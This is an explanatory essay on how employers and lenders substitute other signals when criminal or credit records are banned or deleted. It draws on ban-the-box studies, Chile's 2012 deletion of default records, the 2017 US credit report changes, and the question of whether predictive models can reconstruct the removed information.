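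A ban's average effect on employment is probably close to zero, but that average does not show most of the changes in who gets hired. Whether the laws succeeded depends on how one weighs the gain to a person with unpaid bills who gets a job against the loss to the person with paid bills who would otherwise have got it.

### Banning the box

Many American job applications used to include a box to tick if the applicant had a criminal conviction. Thirty-five states and more than 150 cities and counties have passed "ban the box" laws, which usually let employers ask about convictions only later in the hiring process.

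For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws there barred employers from asking about criminal records on applications. They varied whether the applicant had a conviction and whether his name was distinctively Black or white. Employers that asked about convictions were 63% more likely to call an applicant without one, so the question had harmed people with records. At the companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it.

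Agan and Starr conclude that employers used race to guess who had a criminal record, and exaggerated the real difference between Black and white applicants. White applicants with a conviction gained the most, apparently because employers assumed they had none, while Black applicants without a conviction were worse off.

In *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”*, Doleac and Hansen (2018) used national survey data from 2004 to 2014 to measure employment rather than callbacks. They found that ban-the-box laws reduced employment among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Older Black men with little education, who are less likely to have left prison recently, became more likely to work. This pattern suggests that employers were guessing at recent convictions rather than avoiding Black workers in general, which would also hurt young Black men with clean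 records.

Later work has weakened the employment result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* corrected errors in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. The estimate stayed much the same in the survey they had used, but a larger survey, which should have been better able to detect an effect, showed no significant one. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, also found no systematic link between the laws and employment among men with little education, whatever their age or race.

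The laws may not have helped people with records much either. *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (Rose, 2021) linked court and earnings records for roughly 300,000 people in Washington State and found that a 2013 Seattle law, which covered both public and private employers, had a negligible effect on their work and pay. Employers could still run a check after an initial screening and reject people then. Many people with convictions may also have applied only to firms that were willing to hire them.

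Rose's findings are consistent with the field experiment. Only 37% of the stores in Agan and Starr's sample had used the box, and across all employers, callbacks rose slightly for both Black and white applicants. The fictitious men also applied everywhere, while real applicants choose where to apply. The experiment is strong evidence that some employers substitute race for missing information, but it is much less certain how many young men lost work as a result.

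Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?* that employers may also turn to other criteria that are correlated with a criminal record. For example, employers could demand an unbroken work history without considering race at all.

### Deleted debts in Chile and America

In February 2012 Chile ordered its credit bureaus to stop reporting existing defaults for anyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in total. Supporters presented the law as relief for people the 2010 earthquake had pushed into debt. The law wiped the records of 2.8 million people, 21% of all adults. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) uses data on every bank borrower in the country, including the deleted defaults, to work out which borrowers the deletion made look safer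 and which it made look riskier.

Borrowing rose by 11.8% among those who looked safer and fell by 6.4% among those who looked riskier. The second group was larger, so total borrowing across both groups fell by 3.5%. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* (2019), which describes an early version of the study, about 600,000 people gained and 2 million lost. Those who lost most were relatively poor people who had never defaulted and had borrowed little, because without the records they looked most like people who had defaulted.

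Small loans also became more expensive after the deletion. Their median interest rate, which had been 26%, rose by 5.3 percentage points and reached almost 35% within a year. The rate on large loans didn't change. New defaults accumulated, and three years later the bureaus listed nearly as many people as before the deletion.

A deletion of US credit records in 2017 had milder effects. After a settlement with state attorneys general about errors in credit reports, the three national bureaus removed all civil judgments (court rulings such as orders to pay a debt) and about half of all tax liens (official claims for unpaid tax). Fulford and Nagypál (2020), in *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied people with credit scores of 700 or below, of whom 11.8% had such a record. For those with a record, losing it raised the chance of having a credit card by 2.3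 percentage points and of having a car loan by 1.3 points.

To find out who lost out from this, Fulford and Nagypál compared borrowers who had never had such a record. As in the example with 50 bad records, these borrowers should lose more if many people in their group, defined by state and credit score, did have one. Credit did move from clean borrowers in those groups to clean borrowers in groups where such records were rare. Total credit didn't change much. Another version of *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports smaller gains for people whose record was removed, but finds that low scorers and areas with many African American residents gained on balance.

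The scale of the two deletions probably explains much of the difference. Chile's law covered 84% of all bank borrowers in default. In America, lenders still saw late payments, debts and bankruptcies, and having a judgment deleted most commonly raised a borrower's credit score by only 15 points.

### Can a model rebuild what the law removed?

Deleting the credit record barely changes a learned model's estimates if other facts reveal who has a bad one. In the lender's example, a person's estimated risk is 5% plus 25 percentage points times the probability that they have a bad record. For a renter, that probability is 15 in 40, which gives a risk of 14.4%. Housing alone is a crude guide, but a model with hundreds of facts about spending, phone use and address might put the probability at 95% for one renter and 1% for another. Their estimated risks would be 28.8% and 5.3%, almost the same as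 before the deletion.

A model can learn to infer the missing record without anyone instructing it to. Training gives weight to whatever helps predict default, and once the record is removed, facts correlated with it become more useful. This leaves lawmakers with a trade-off, because the more accurately a model infers the record, the less the law harms borrowers with clean records, but the less it helps the people it was meant to help.

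In the Chilean study, Liberman and colleagues measured how far the remaining data could replace the deleted records. They trained machine learning models to predict bank defaults, once with the credit bureau records and once from bank data alone. Without the records, the predictions were less accurate. They were systematically too high for people with no bureau defaults and too low for people with them, so the bank data only partly replaced the missing information. But the predictions hardly changed for people with large loans and a higher rate of bank defaults. Their other data already contained most of the relevant information, so deleting the records did little to help them.

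The researchers also simulated a ban on using gender, which raised predicted default disproportionately for women. The predictions would have stayed the same if the other facts had fully revealed who was a woman, so here too those facts were an imperfect substitute.

These are the researchers' models, not the banks', and they relied on borrowing and repayment data. A lender that can also see what people buy or how they use their phones might recover much more of the banned information. The rise in interest rates and the fall in lending to borrowers with clean records suggest that Chilean lenders couldn't do this in 2012.

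### Removing information and forbidding its use

Chile's law and the American settlement took records away from every lender. A ban on social scoring, such as Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, leaves the data in place but forbids certain uses of them. The credit-check bans are a closer parallel, because banks still read the reports but a hiring manager may not use debts to judge someone's fitness for a job.

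Forbidding a use of information can also make safe customers pay for risky ones. The CARD Act, a 2009 American law, restricted when credit card companies could raise a customer's interest rate, so they could make less use of what they learned about that customer over time. *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market* (Nelson, 2025) treats this as a restriction on how lenders use information in pricing. An earlier version, *Private Information and Price Regulation* (2018), reports that the lowest rates rose by more than two percentage points for subprime borrowers, and that more customers left the market where the lowest rates had risen most. The financial crisis was disrupting the market at the same time, so these changes are harder to attribute to the law.

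Banning the use of a fact differs from deleting it in other ways. A lender that still holds the forbidden facts can test whether its permitted ones are standing in for them, and an inspector can ask to see the result. Neither can check this once the facts are deleted. But a recruiter who can still see a forbidden fact may be influenced by it and give another reason for the decision.

The effect of a ban also depends on whether the banned fact predicts anything. If people with bad records defaulted exactly as often as everyone else, deleting the records would not change a lender's estimates, and the lender would have nothing to replace. Late library books probably don't help predict whether someone needs a benefit, so a town that is banned from counting them loses little useful information. Credit scores that insurers use to predict claims are a harder case, because safe drivers with good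 credit would pay more without them.

Losing some accuracy may still be worthwhile. Besides barring lenders from considering race or sex, American law makes credit bureaus drop most negative entries after seven years, even if they still predict default. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* estimates that removing old bankruptcies from credit reports substantially helps the people affected, with little loss to society. Liberman and colleagues, whose results are among the least favourable to deletion, describe the losses they measured as the price of insurance. Anybody might fall into debt after an earthquake, and deleting the record protects people from being shut out of credit for years.

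*Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part III*, the legal scholar Zatz's reply to critics of ban the box, concludes a series arguing that the fault lies with employers who stereotype, not with the law that stops them asking about criminal records. This is right about blame, since a young man who loses an interview because of his race has a complaint against the employer. But lawmakers can foresee the stereotyping, and they choose who will bear the risk of it. When Chile deleted default records, much of the burden fell on poor people who had paid their debts. Anyone who defends deletion as fair has to explain why these people should bear it instead of taxpayers or the banks.

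### What encourages substitution

Deciders switch signals most easily when they have many to choose from. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* found that removing a bankruptcy from Americans' credit reports markedly increased their borrowing but had no effect on their employment or earnings. Lenders depend on the credit report, but employers also have interviews, references and CVs, so banning one signal may change little in hiring.

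The effect of banning a signal depends partly on the quality of what replaces it. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements for new graduates. They propose a model in which discrimination grows with the share of the decision that rests on subjective judgement. For management jobs, Black men and women, white women and Hispanic men received 28% to 43% fewer callbacks than otherwise identical white men. A ban that leads employers to rely less on records and more on impressions could therefore increase discrimination. Better information can reduce it. Doleac and Hansen cite research by Wozniak, who found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% where employers required drug tests, because applicants who didn't use drugs could now prove it.

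Employers also find it easier to exclude a whole group when they have plenty of other applicants. Doleac and Hansen found larger losses for young Black men when national unemployment was high, and smaller losses where Black people made up more of the population.

The design of the law also matters. Ban the box only delays the question about criminal records, so an employer determined to avoid people with convictions can still reject them later. The credit-check bans apply throughout hiring but have wide exemptions. Demos (2016), an American policy organisation, found no successful legal action under any of them. Ballance and colleagues found that credit checks requested from one large bureau fell by only about 7% to 11% after a ban, though their data were noisy and included exempt jobs. Some employers may not have needed a substitute because they kept using credit checks.

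Public employers seem to follow such rules more closely. Ballance and colleagues found some of the largest job gains from credit-check bans in government. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* describes research that found ban-the-box rules for public jobs helped people with criminal records, and found no evidence of racial stereotyping.

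A ban on one item, such as credit reports, doesn't restrict any other signal. The EU's ban on social scoring isn't limited to one item, so an employer that replaced credit scores with an AI rating of applicants' shopping would risk breaking the same rule. The employer could still let a manager decide based on personal impressions, such as how applicants dress.

Banning the substitute as well isn't enough. Racial discrimination in hiring was already illegal when Agan and Starr ran their study, and no single employer's file would have shown the pattern they found. They could see it only because they sent matched applications before and after the law changed. An authority that wants to catch substitution would need to do something similar, or at least record who was being selected before the ban.
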